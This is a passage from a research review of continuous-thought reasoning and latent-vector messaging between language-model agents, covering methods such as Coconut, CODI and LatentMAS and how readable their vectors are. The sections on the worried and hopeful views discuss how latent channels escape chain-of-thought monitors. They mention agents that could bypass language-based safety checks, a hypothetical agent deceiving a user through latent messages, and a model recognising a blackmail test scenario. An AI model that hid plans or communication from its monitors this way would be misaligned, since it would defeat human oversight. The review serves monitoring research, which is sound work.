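Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages models to exploit shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require combining several facts, and added passages hinting at the right answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when a passage hinted at the right answer, 13% without a passage, and close to zero when the passage hinted at a wrong answer. Its reliance on hints jumped after the first round of training, which is when Coconut introduces thoughts, but by then the model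 had also seen more of the biased data. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained for just as long on written steps.

Chang and colleagues trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with Coconut and CODI. Removing every thought changed 10.7% of the answers, within the range Zhang and colleagues found for swaps. Keeping only the first thought reduced this to 8.7%. This small difference is weak evidence that early thoughts are hubs, though the larger effects of early thoughts in GPT-2 trained with Coconut also suggest it.

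Chang and colleagues' main evidence comes from targeted edits to an early thought. Rotating the thought towards a vector associated with an answer changed 21.5% of the answers, and moving it one small step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. Such edits can have more effect than removal because they are designed to change the output. These results show that the answer depends on the thought's value, but not that the model had stored a plan there. The paper reports no random edits of the same size for comparison.

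They also transplanted whole sequences of thoughts from one problem to another and interpreted the result as the transfer of a reasoning plan. Only 2.5% of the answers changed. The output moved towards the donor problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, which is about what chance would give if that figure only counts the direction of movement. But related edits raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in every setting they tested. This is modest evidence that the thoughts can be steered usefully.

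### One value, readable in six places

The running-total task that Liang and Pan used is simple enough that we can trace where the model stores an intermediate value and where it later reads that value. They trained a three-layer transformer on the task with CODI, using a modulus of 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which is 5 modulo 50, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

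The intermediate value (5 in this example) was readable in all six thoughts. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 36% and 71%, and a probe gave it almost 100%. Liang and Pan then changed the second input, so that the model computed a different intermediate value, and restored one state at a time from the original run. Restoring the state at the marker before the first thought could bring back the right answer every time. Restoring the first thought did so about 80% of the time, and the second about 70%. Restoring the later thoughts never did, although the value was just as readable there.

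In another test, Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to any of the thoughts or the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Giving it back access to any one of the first four thoughts recovered most of the accuracy. The third and fourth thoughts can thus supply the value when nothing else does, which suggests they are not just idle copies. Restoring either of them alone may fail because the first two thoughts still supply the wrong value.

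The model copies the last input straight from the question to the answer position, bypassing the thoughts, and restoring the thoughts doesn't correct an error in that input. Someone who decoded every thought perfectly would know the 5 but not the 4, so they couldn't work out the answer from the thoughts alone.

The earlier values stopped being readable once a chain had four or more steps, and on chains of 31 steps even 20 thoughts didn't reliably make them readable again. When a prime number such as 41 replaced 50, no intermediate values were readable and accuracy dropped sharply. With a prime, multiplication never merges two different totals into one, so the model can't discard earlier inputs. Liang and Pan got similar results with arbitrary lookup tables, in which they controlled how many steps merged different states.

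The training objective also affects whether values are readable. On long chains, the readable values survived without the term that aligns CODI's hidden states with its teacher's. They disappeared when the model was also not trained to write out the steps. This supports the suspicion that thoughts are readable largely because the same network has learned to put its steps into words.

### Why the studies disagree

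Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set a single thought to zero in several models, on several tasks, and counted how many answers changed. In several models, 10% to 20% or more changed on GSM8k, but mostly less than 10% changed on commonsense questions. A model can often work out the answer to a commonsense question while it processes the question, so the answer depends less on the thoughts.

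The model and its training also matter. In the same experiments, Coconut changed more answers than CODI, and stronger base models changed fewer than weaker ones. This may partly explain why thoughts seem less important at 7 or 8 billion parameters than in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues also trained their larger models for only one pass through the data at each stage of the curriculum, compared with five in the original Coconut work.

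Different interventions also test different things. Removing all the thoughts tests whether the model can solve the problem without them, but it may fail because it was never trained to do so. Swapping in thoughts from another problem keeps the input similar to what the model saw in training and tests whether the thoughts' specific content matters. An edit chosen to change the answer tests whether the thoughts can affect it at all, so this intervention will nearly always show the largest effect.

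The conclusion can even depend on how researchers read the thoughts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* used two methods to estimate how much each thought supported the two answers to yes-or-no questions. Scoring the answers in the model's usual answer format showed one answer dominating from the first thought. Reading the thoughts through a separate prompt showed both answers keeping substantial support until the last thought. Nobody has shown which method better reflects what the model goes on to use.

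Some results remain unexplained. Removing pause tokens lowers accuracy by 5 points on GPT-2 and 23 on Llama, although the two models had the same curriculum and almost the same starting accuracy. The model with the disturbed curriculum loses 4 points on ProsQA without its thoughts, but neither patching nor the search for sensitive directions located what it had lost. None of these studies trained a pause-token control at 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the loop contributes anything at that size.

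### What a decoded pattern needs

A decoded pattern supports a claim about how a model reasons only if it passes two tests. The first is a comparison with a matched control that lacks the proposed mechanism. If the claim is that the loop carries out a search, the control needs the same data, curriculum and number of positions, but no loop. A plain GPT-2 is not enough, because it differs in data, curriculum and number of positions as well as lacking the loop.

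The second test is to change the decoded content and see whether the answer changes. Ideally, researchers replace one value with another and predict the new answer, as Cywiński and colleagues did when they replaced 16 with 20 in a CODI thought and checked whether the answer became 28. They then compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. If the answer stays the same, the content may still matter, since the model may have a second copy. Researchers then need to change or block all the copies together, as Liang and Pan did.

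The search pattern on ProsQA fails both tests, because it appears without the loop and the answers don't depend on the thoughts. In arithmetic, swapping the intermediate results changes the answer in the predicted direction at least some of the time, which is good evidence that the model uses them. But these results also appear in the pause-token model, so they aren't evidence that a continuous-thought loop is needed to produce them.

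## How are latent messages made, and how do they differ from continuous thoughts?

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveyed 18 systems that use latent messages and found that key-value caches were the most common kind, ahead of hidden states and embeddings. The kind of message affects how much of the sender's computation reaches the receiver and which tools can be used to read it.

### Mixed embeddings

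*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system, CIPHER, in which several models debate a question without choosing words. At each position, an agent produces a probability-weighted average of token embeddings, as Soft Thinking and CoT2 later did within one model. The agent feeds each average back to itself and usually stops when the nearest token embedding is that of the end-of-text marker. The other agents receive the whole sequence as part of their prompts and reply in the same form. After the last round, the system converts each average to its nearest token to get a written answer.

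In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 70B writes a 9 where the right digit is 6. A text message would contain only the 9, but a mixture also contains some of the 6, which another agent might pick up. Pham and colleagues reported that debates using mixtures were 0.5% to 5.0% more accurate than text debates on five reasoning datasets.

Pham and colleagues point out that people can read these messages by looking up the nearest tokens. But in this example the lookup would probably return only the 9, omitting the information that the mixture adds to text. A developer could get a complete record by logging the probabilities. The agents need the same tokenizer but not the same embeddings, since the same probabilities can weight either model's embedding table.

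### Hidden states

A hidden state can contain intermediate results that never show up in the next-token probabilities. In AC, a method published by Ramesh and Li in 2025, the sender passes the receiver its hidden state for the last token of its prompt. The receiver either replaces its own last-token state with this one or averages the two. Like a continuous thought, the message is a single vector, but it enters the network at an intermediate layer instead of at the input.

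In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) removed or kept the hidden states of particular tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the last token's state mattered most in the later layers. Overwriting that state can therefore destroy information the receiver has computed about its own prompt.

They also tried placing all the sender's hidden states before the receiver's, which preserves the receiver's last token. This worked only when the states were taken from the sender's early layers and inserted into the receiver's early layers. Even then, it saved little computation compared with giving the receiver the original text. Other systems, such as Interlat, train an adapter to help the receiver use the sender's hidden states.

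### LatentMAS, step by step

A key-value cache avoids this problem because the receiver can attend to the sender's computation without losing its own. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a system called LatentMAS. In its sequential version, four copies of one model act as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver.

The planner first reads its instructions and the question as ordinary tokens, which fills its cache at every layer. It then runs a loop like Coconut's, usually for 10 to 80 steps, though it hasn't been trained to do so. It multiplies the hidden states by a fixed *alignment matrix* to make them more like ordinary embeddings.

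After the last step, the system copies the planner's cache, which covers its prompt and its latent thoughts. It places each layer's keys and values before the critic's own at the same layer, so the critic can attend to them as if they were an earlier part of its own context. The critic then reads its instructions, runs its own latent steps and passes on the accumulated cache. The last agent, the solver, has access to three agents' prompts and thoughts, and it writes the answer in text.

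Zou and colleagues call this transfer lossless and prove that the receiver computes the same result from the cache as it would from the sender's original inputs. This holds because the same model always stores the same keys and values for the same inputs. The proof covers only the transfer, so it doesn't show that the thoughts contain anything useful.

They also estimate that one latent thought in Qwen3-4B can hold as much information as 235.7 tokens. They assume that a hidden state combines 2,560 independent features, each of which can be positive, negative or absent. That allows 3^2560 states, about as many as there are possible sequences of 236 tokens.

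This is a theoretical capacity, not a measurement of what the thoughts contain. The latent steps involve no random choices, so the model's weights and the sender's context determine the thoughts. A thought can therefore contain something the sender worked out from its context and weights, but no information from anywhere else.

### Does the alignment matrix matter?

If a hidden state points in the output matrix's direction for "30", the alignment matrix should turn it into the input embedding for "30". Writing the hidden state h as a row, LatentMAS computes the next input r as

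$$r = a\,\frac{hW_a}{\lVert hW_a \rVert}, \qquad W_a = (W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}} + \lambda I)^{-1} W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{in}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ is the embedding table, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output matrix, a is the average length of an input embedding, and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula for $W_a$ gives the best linear fit from $W_{\text{out}}$ to $W_{\text{in}}$, so $W_a$ requires no training.

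Zou and colleagues reported that the alignment matrix raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three benchmarks. But *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports no statistically significant loss on any of three benchmarks when the matrix is replaced with the identity, which leaves the direction of every vector unchanged. On code generation, a random matrix with a matching spectrum did better than the real one.

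Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *LatentLens*. They tested two Qwen3 models on seven benchmarks with 20 latent steps per agent. The table gives average accuracy, including for a control that passes on the earlier agents' encoded prompts but no latent thoughts.

| Model | With matrix | Without matrix | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.9% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 81.5% | 81.6% |

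Qwen3-4B uses the same table for input and output, so its alignment matrix is almost exactly the identity and removing it changes little. Qwen3-8B has two separate tables, and even the best linear map from one to the other leaves an error 92% as large as the input table itself, compared with 100% for a matrix of zeros. Using this map as the alignment matrix lowers accuracy by 17 points on average. The drop is largest on code. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, accuracy is 26.5% with the matrix and 75.1% without it.

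Zou and colleagues plotted hidden states from Qwen3-4B moving back towards the input embeddings after alignment. A near-identity matrix can't change a vector's direction much, so the shift in that model must come almost entirely from rescaling.

Studies of LatentMAS may not all have used the alignment matrix. The instructions for its code, as copied by GitHub user xay2001 in *MutiCache*, describe alignment as optional, depending on the task and model. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) distinguishes a default version from an aligned one and reports results for the default.

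This could help explain the conflicting results for Qwen3-14B, which also has separate tables. Zou and colleagues found that its accuracy on three tasks rose until about 40 to 80 latent steps. When Yang and colleagues used the matrix, the model's average accuracy fell from 72.1% at 10 steps to 7.2% at 80. Without the matrix, their 8B model stayed between 81% and 82% regardless of the number of steps, but they don't report the same test for the 14B model.

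Messages are also easier to read without the matrix. The vector that re-enters the model is then a rescaled top-layer state, and rescaling doesn't change the order in which the logit lens ranks tokens. When a model with separate tables uses the matrix, a reader should apply the logit lens to the state before it is multiplied by the matrix.

### Caches without latent thoughts

In Shi and colleagues' system, KVComm, the sender reads a document in a single pass, with no latent loop, and passes on its keys and values from selected layers. The receiver, which has only a question about the document, attends to them at the same layers. Shi and colleagues select layers where attention from the question to the document is high, and also favour layers near a chosen depth. A single example can be enough to make the selection. In some tests, using 30% of the layers gave results comparable to letting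 one model read both the document and the question. The two agents must be copies of one model or fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

Cache-to-Cache, by Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), connects models of different families and sizes. Both models read the same input. At each layer n of the receiver, a trained network called a fuser combines the receiver's cache $C_n$ with the sender's cache from a matching layer, $C^S_{g(n)}$, and adds the result to the receiver's own:

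$$C'_n = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, C^S_{g(n)}\big)$$

A learned gate can switch this addition off at any layer. Training leaves both language models frozen and adjusts the fuser based only on how well the receiver predicts the right response. Some translation is necessary. When Fu and colleagues plotted caches from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the two lay far apart until a trained network converted one into the other's format.

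### Messages and continuous thoughts compared

| System | What the receiver gets | Models | Training for this purpose | Sender's encoded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, CODI | Its own last hidden state | One model | On written solutions | Already in its own cache |
| CIPHER | Mixed embeddings | Same tokenizer | None | Not included |
| LatentMAS | Cache of prompt and thoughts | Copies of one model | None | Included |
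| KVComm | Cache from some layers | Same base model | None | The whole message |
| Cache-to-Cache | Additions to its own cache | Can differ | Fuser only | Blended in |

In Coconut, the same network produces and uses each thought, and the question and task stay the same. A latent message goes to an agent with different instructions. Its meaning is harder to establish because a critic and a solver may use different parts of the same cache. However, the transfer is a convenient point for observers to record or replace everything one agent sends another.

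Latent messages should be about as easy to read as continuous thoughts when the sender and receiver share weights, since a tool that works on the sender's states also works on the receiver's. They should be harder to read when the weights differ, because a fuser may write information in directions that neither model's output matrix can translate into words. An observer can still isolate what Cache-to-Cache adds by running the receiver alone on the same input and subtracting its cache from the fused one, but would then have to decode the difference.

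Private information can make latent messages easier or harder to read. Continuous thoughts often leave out numbers that the model can look up in the question. But if only the sender has the necessary facts, the message has to include them in some form that the receiver can use.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave only the sender a list of invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". An observer who decodes that sentence from the message can't have guessed it from the receiver's question. But an observer who hasn't seen the sender's prompt may not know what to look for. Forward chaining, for example, builds candidate calculations from the numbers in the question, so it would have little to start from if only the sender had those numbers. Ordinary benchmarks don't create this difference in what agents know, because they give every LatentMAS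 agent the question.

Messages can also be far larger than continuous thoughts. A typical Coconut run on GPT-2 has six thoughts of 768 numbers each. Qwen3-4B caches 2,048 numbers per position in each of its 36 layers, so the cache for 20 latent thoughts contains nearly 1.5 million numbers, not counting the prompt. This should make messages harder to interpret, because the information could be in many more places. Keys and values are also projections of hidden states, so the logit lens doesn't apply to them directly.

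But most of the LatentMAS cache is redundant. Anyone with the model's weights can rebuild it from the sender's context and the 20 vectors that entered the bottom layer, which contain only about 51,000 numbers in total. Rebuilding it also recovers the hidden states at every layer, and the logit lens does work on those. The size of a message is therefore a bigger obstacle for someone who intercepts only the cache than for a developer who can rerun the sender. Coconut also leaves a cache, although researchers usually examine the thoughts themselves.

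The effect of LatentMAS's lack of training is less clear. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which is probably one reason their thoughts are readable. LatentMAS agents never learn to put the result of a step into a vector, so there may be no such result to find. But they have also had no opportunity to develop a private code. A LatentMAS agent's first thought is the same state it would otherwise have used to predict its first word, so the logit lens should work on it.

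Later thoughts should be harder to read, because the model's inputs are unlike those it was trained on. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 79.5% with one latent step per agent to 64.3% with 80. At 20 steps, replacing the thoughts with zeros brought accuracy back to 78.9%, so the extra positions themselves did not cause the drop. A failure to decode these later thoughts could mean that they contain little worth decoding. Cache-to-Cache, by contrast, trains its fuser, but only to improve the receiver's predictions, so nothing in the training keeps the fuser's output readable.

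Finally, a LatentMAS message includes the sender's encoded prompt as well as its thoughts. The prompt should be easier to read because the model encodes its tokens in the ordinary way, but an observer could mistake information from the prompt for the sender's reasoning. For example, if the planner is working on Carmen's puzzles, an observer could recover "3 crosswords" and "10 minutes" from its cache simply because they are in the question. Reading only the positions of the latent thoughts doesn't fully solve this, because those thoughts can attend to the prompt and copy from it. Recovering a result that isn't in the question, such as 30, would be better evidence that the observer had read some of the planner's reasoning.

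## What do the findings on continuous thoughts predict about latent messages?

Findings about continuous thoughts apply to latent messages only by analogy. The argument has three premises:

1. Transformers produce continuous thoughts and latent messages in the same way, and both affect later computation by the same routes.
2. Each property that researchers have found in continuous thoughts has a cause, such as the architecture, pretraining on text, the task or the training in latent reasoning.
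3. If a message-passing system shares that cause, and nothing else about the system cancels its effect, its messages will have the same property.

Each prediction about latent messages depends on an assumption about what caused the original finding, and most of the uncertainty is about that assumption. For example, the logit lens showed 30 in a Coconut thought about Carmen's puzzles. If pretraining on text made that number readable, LatentMAS messages should be readable too, because LatentMAS agents are ordinary pretrained models. But they may not be if the number was readable because Coconut was trained on written solutions, since LatentMAS agents have no such training.

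The analogy between continuous thoughts and latent messages is strongest for LatentMAS, whose agents run a loop like Coconut's, and weakest for Cache-to-Cache, whose fuser rewrites the message for a different model.

### Prediction 1: untrained messages between copies of one model are largely readable

With the logit lens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could usually recover the intermediate results behind correct answers to arithmetic problems. This finding carries over to agents that nobody has trained to exchange messages only if a pretrained model's states are readable by default. That is plausible, because pretraining fits a model's top-layer states to its output matrix, and nothing has since moved a LatentMAS agent's states away from that fit.

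The main evidence for such a default is that Aswal and colleagues decoded intermediate results about as often from a Llama 1B with no training on the task as from CODI. They decoded almost none from a GPT-2 with no such training, so the default may exist only in more capable models.

The prediction would fail if changing a message changed the receiver's answer, but the logit lens and probes detected the sender's intermediate results in that message hardly more often than results from unrelated problems. The message has to affect the answer because a message with no effect may contain nothing to decode. The intermediate results also have to be absent from the sender's prompt, because the cache includes that prompt.

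### Prediction 2: values are easier to recover than the operations that link them

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found operators such as "+" so rarely that they left them out of their search. The order of the steps may be hard to recover too. Aswal and colleagues checked whether each thought matched the written step in the same position. In every model they tested, the match became much worse at later steps.

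However, iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* report that in informal experiments on a CODI-trained Llama 1B, the correct operations were much more likely than incorrect ones at the same point. The two results could both be right, because a correct operation can be more likely than the incorrect ones without reaching the top ten.

The extra premise is that the sender finishes its calculations, so the receiver needs only the results. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but a planning agent may leave the calculations to a solving agent. The planner's message would then have to convey which operations to perform, and those might be as readable as values.

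The prediction would be wrong if a reader who sees only the message could identify operations as reliably as values. The test should offer the same number of options for both, because guessing one of four operators is much easier than guessing one of thousands of numbers. It should also use values that don't reveal the operation. For example, 10, 3 and 30 imply multiplication, but 2, 2 and 4 fit both multiplication and addition.

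### Prediction 3: a message vector rarely holds several plans in balance

Liu expects the opposite, arguing that a hidden state contains the alternatives a model considered and their relative probabilities, which are lost when the model picks a token. A hidden state does determine a probability for every possible next token, but different next tokens don't necessarily correspond to different plans.

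Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch. The entropy of the token probabilities fell sharply in the last layers of the pretrained models, including those fine-tuned with Coconut, but fell much less in the models trained from scratch. On arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues found that a single thought rarely yielded two or more different intermediate results in any of the models.

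These findings apply to the vectors that agents send each other if pretraining causes the commitment to one option and no later training reverses it. They apply to each vector separately, not to the whole message, so a planner that runs 40 latent steps could still work through one plan and then another, as it could in text.

The prediction would be wrong if a reader could regularly decode two plans with similar weights from one position, and if deleting either plan changed what the receiver did. The test would also need to include problems with only one sensible plan for comparison, because two plans for the same problem often share numbers and words.

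### Prediction 4: receivers often don't need messages on tasks they can solve alone

Coconut hardly needs its continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, which it seems to solve while processing the question. On other tasks, their value varies. Cywiński and colleagues found that, in a single model, continuous thoughts raised accuracy over direct answers by 15.6 percentage points on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but lowered it by 0.3 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

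The prediction holds for messages only if the receiver has the question and relies on its own work when that work is good enough. The first condition is met on ordinary benchmarks, where every LatentMAS agent sees the question. The second is less certain, because a receiver might rely on a message even when it could solve the problem without it.

Average accuracy can't settle this, because no message can improve the receiver's score on a problem it already gets right. A better test is to give the receiver a *mismatched message*, a well-formed message from a different problem. The prediction fails if this often moves answers that would otherwise be right towards the other problem's answer. If the answers only get worse, the message may be a distraction.

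### Prediction 5: the receiver may not use what a reader can decode

Aswal and colleagues also found Coconut's readable patterns in models without its feedback loop. They concluded that researchers should treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Similarly, restoring a readable value in the later thoughts of Liang and Pan's small CODI model didn't bring back the right answer.

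If receivers also have several routes to an answer, what can be read from a message should differ from what affects the receiver's answer, as it does with continuous thoughts. Receivers probably have more routes than a single model does, because a LatentMAS receiver can find the same number in the sender's prompt, in the sender's thoughts and in its own copy of the question.

This prediction says only that what can be decoded from a message can differ from what the receiver uses, so one case in which the receiver used a decoded value wouldn't refute it. The prediction would fail if, across models and tasks, the strength of a readout reliably indicated how much replacing the decoded content would change the receiver's answer. Zhang and Emu designed a suitable audit, which intervenes where the message passes from sender to receiver. It separately measures whether the message encodes the sender's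 information, whether the receiver responds to getting a message and to which message it gets, whether problem-specific content improves the result, and whether having a separate agent adds anything.

### Prediction 6: messages become less readable as written language has less influence on training

Written steps influence some systems more than others. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) classifies CODI as weakly supervised because its individual thoughts have no targets. Its example of strong supervision is SIM-CoT, which extends CODI with a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought. A system that trains messages only to help the receiver succeed is less influenced by written steps than either CODI or SIM-CoT.

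Cywiński and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning without written examples may produce "more alien representations", and Liang and Pan's model did lose its readable values on long chains when it wasn't trained on written steps. But this loss isn't inevitable, since some small looped transformers stayed readable after training on final answers alone.

This prediction is compatible with the first one if language pretraining makes states readable by default and later training on task success alone reduces that readability. Untrained LatentMAS messages would then be readable even though they have no supervision from written steps. If models instead have to learn to put readable steps into vectors, untrained messages would be hard to read.

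A direct test would be to train one sender and receiver on task success alone and apply the same tools at regular intervals. If the messages became more useful but stayed just as readable, the prediction would be wrong. Researchers should also retrain their readers at each interval. If the logit lens fails but a retrained reader succeeds, the encoding has changed but the messages are still readable.

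### Reading may work worst when the sender is wrong

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could reconstruct solutions much less often for wrong answers than for right ones. If the same is true of latent messages, a monitor would have more trouble understanding a message when the sender has made a mistake, which is when the monitor most needs to understand it.

The evidence is mixed. Cywiński and colleagues found that the correct intermediate values had high probabilities even when the model's final answer was wrong. Their problems had only two intermediate results, so many of the errors may have occurred in the final calculation. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found, because longer problems are harder both to solve and to reconstruct. Their other method, which searches for a known solution, makes wrong answers look less readable because it requires the correct answer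 to be among the top ten tokens at the position where the model answers. Only 47% to 56% of the wrong answers met this requirement.

A fair test would compare messages from senders that answer correctly with messages from senders that answer incorrectly, on problems of equal length and difficulty. If a reader recovered the sender's actual steps equally often from both, errors would not make messages harder to read. If the reader still recovered them less often when the sender was wrong, failure to decode a message could serve as a warning of an error, though it wouldn't show what the error was.

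These results also concern honest mistakes. A sender that deliberately misleads its receiver may be reasoning competently, so its message need not resemble one from a sender that has miscalculated.

### The worried view

Biddulph (2025), in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, objected that Coconut replaces a readable chain of thought with a "giant inscrutable vector". He added that training on human reasoning keeps a model's reasoning somewhat connected to it, and might bias models against completely alien ways of thinking. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to hack websites. Its plan would be plain in text, but in latent reasoning it would be thousands of numbers that we don't know how to read.

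Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe readable reasoning as an imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity to catch an intent to misbehave. Latent messages could remove the same opportunity in communication between agents. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that a third party can follow an exchange in a shared language but not one in latent messages. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) treats bypassing language as one way to lose monitorability. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), which introduces the Interlat system, acknowledges that agents could use latent communication to get around safety mechanisms that depend on language.

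*Reflections on Neuralese*, whose title uses an informal name for these vectors, makes a more technical argument. It argues that a vector is useful only if it contains information that is lost when a model converts it to a token, so reading the vector as tokens must miss whatever makes it useful.

That argument is too strong, because a vector can also be useful by saving time. A thought that contains only 30 does the same job as the written step "10 × 3 = 30" in fewer passes through the model, and a latent message can spare the receiver from processing text. Applying the output matrix also discards very little. GPT-2's roughly 50,000 token scores are normally enough to recover all 768 numbers in the vector, so most of the loss comes from keeping one token or looking at only the top ten. But people may not be able to interpret the full set of scores, so the practical difficulty remains.

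*Reflections on Neuralese* also describes an early experiment on translating messages between two agents. One agent knew which of two bird pictures had a star and had to tell the other agent. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the starred picture from the message alone. This kind of translation recovers the situation that prompted a message, not the sender's intentions. If a user asks for secure code, one agent's message to another could mean "I'll write it faithfully" or "I'll deceive the user while writing it", and both could be translated as the user's request.

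The best argument against the worried view is that people can monitor a model without a transcript. Ferreira and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020, and tested whether monitors could detect when a model relied on them. A model counted as relying on a hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitors saw only the run with the hint. All the hints were correct, so a matching answer didn't prove that the model had copied the hint.

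The models were versions of Llama 1B that answered directly, wrote out their steps, or used CODI or SIM-CoT. On arithmetic, a correct hint lowered the original CODI model's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%, so Ferreira and colleagues trained all the models further to exploit hints.

A probe on the model's internal states at the answer was the most consistent monitor, whether the model reasoned in text or in vectors. Monitors that read written steps matched the probe on arithmetic, where a copied answer often contradicts the steps, but did worse on commonsense questions because many explanations can support the same answer. For the latent models, monitors trained on text decoded from the thoughts also matched the probe on arithmetic but not on commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access to the model's internals matter more than whether it reasons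 in text or in vectors.

This is encouraging for a developer who runs both agents, but it is little help to an outside observer who doesn't have the weights. Someone reading a transcript can also notice misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for, while a probe for hints detects only reliance on hints.

### The hopeful view

iter.ca argues that latent reasoning might be better for safety than written reasoning if good interpretability tools existed. A latent thought compresses several words into one vector, so there are fewer items to interpret and it is harder to spread one idea across many tokens. A model may also find it harder to fake a latent thought, since there is no readable version to make look innocent.

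The case for this view gets stronger if written reasoning becomes less reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect indicators of monitorability: how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Better base models and some architectural changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI expects its models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as they scale.

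Tools that read internal states can also reveal things a model leaves out of its text. According to The Decoder, Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The model's written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but the decoded descriptions included "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the decoded descriptions showed the model recognising a test more than 5% of the time, while its written reasoning rarely mentioned one.

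But having fewer vectors doesn't make them easier to interpret, because each one may contain more. For example, when iter.ca tried to train a reader to describe CODI's thoughts, the descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the reader replied "72", which was the final answer. All its training tasks had involved the final answer, and nobody had correct descriptions of the thoughts to train it on instead. iter.ca still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

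The compression argument also applies poorly to LatentMAS, because its agents never learn to fit a whole thought into one vector and their messages include a large cache. An observer may therefore have more to examine than in a text message.

A more modest hope is that latent and written reasoning will complement each other. In a comment on Arike (2025), *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, the blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens, argued that if latent reasoning makes a model more capable, its developers may combine it with written steps to solve still harder problems, rather than have the model write less. Arike replied that even then, among similarly capable models, the safest is the one that can do the least reasoning without writing, because it has less room to form a hidden plan.

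The same disagreement applies to agents that use both text and latent messages. Liu describes a hybrid approach in which agents use text for final answers and justifications, and latent messages for intermediate exchanges. This would preserve a readable record, but the record would be of limited use for oversight if the receiver's decisions depended on information found only in the latent messages.

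## Does the receiving agent use what the message contains?

Agents that exchange latent messages sometimes get more answers right than an agent working alone, but this doesn't show that the receiver uses what the messages contain. A message might help only by getting the receiver to answer in the right format, and a message about a different problem could do that just as well.

Researchers drew this distinction before language models began to exchange messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which they could send each other symbols. In one case, an agent's messages gave information about its next move but had no effect on the other agent. Lowe and colleagues called the link between a message and its sender *positive signaling* and the effect of a message on its receiver *positive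 listening*. Most measures then in use detected only positive signaling.

### The mismatched-message test

To test whether a receiver uses a message, researchers keep the receiver, its instructions and its question the same and change only the message. The receiver gets the right message, no message, a message it has generated for itself, or a mismatched message from a different problem. If A is the receiver's accuracy under each condition, then

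$$\underbrace{A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{none}}}_{\text{overall effect}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{mismatched}} - A_{\text{none}})}_{\text{presence effect}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{mismatched}})}_{\text{content effect}}$$

The presence effect is how much accuracy the receiver gains or loses from getting any well-formed message. The content effect is how much it gains from getting the right message rather than a mismatched one. The two effects always add up to the total effect of the message, because the mismatched accuracy cancels out.

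A positive content effect can arise because the right message helps, the mismatched one misleads, or both. In each case, the receiver must be using information specific to the problem the message came from.

### Opposing effects on maths problems

Zhang and Emu ran this test on LatentMAS, where the message is a cache of the sender's prompt and latent thoughts. For each problem they used four mismatched messages of about the right length and averaged the results. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's word problems, Zhang and Emu found

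$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

in percentage points. A mismatched message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and replacing it with the right message won back 5.17. The 95% confidence intervals for both components exclude zero. Someone who saw only the overall effect of −1.00 might conclude that the receiver ignores its messages, when in fact it responds both to getting a message and to which message it gets.

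They repeated the test with Qwen3-8B and on two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH-500 (competition-level maths). A run here is one attempt at one problem with the right message.

| Model and benchmark | Runs | Overall effect | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 300 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 120 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
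| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 160 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
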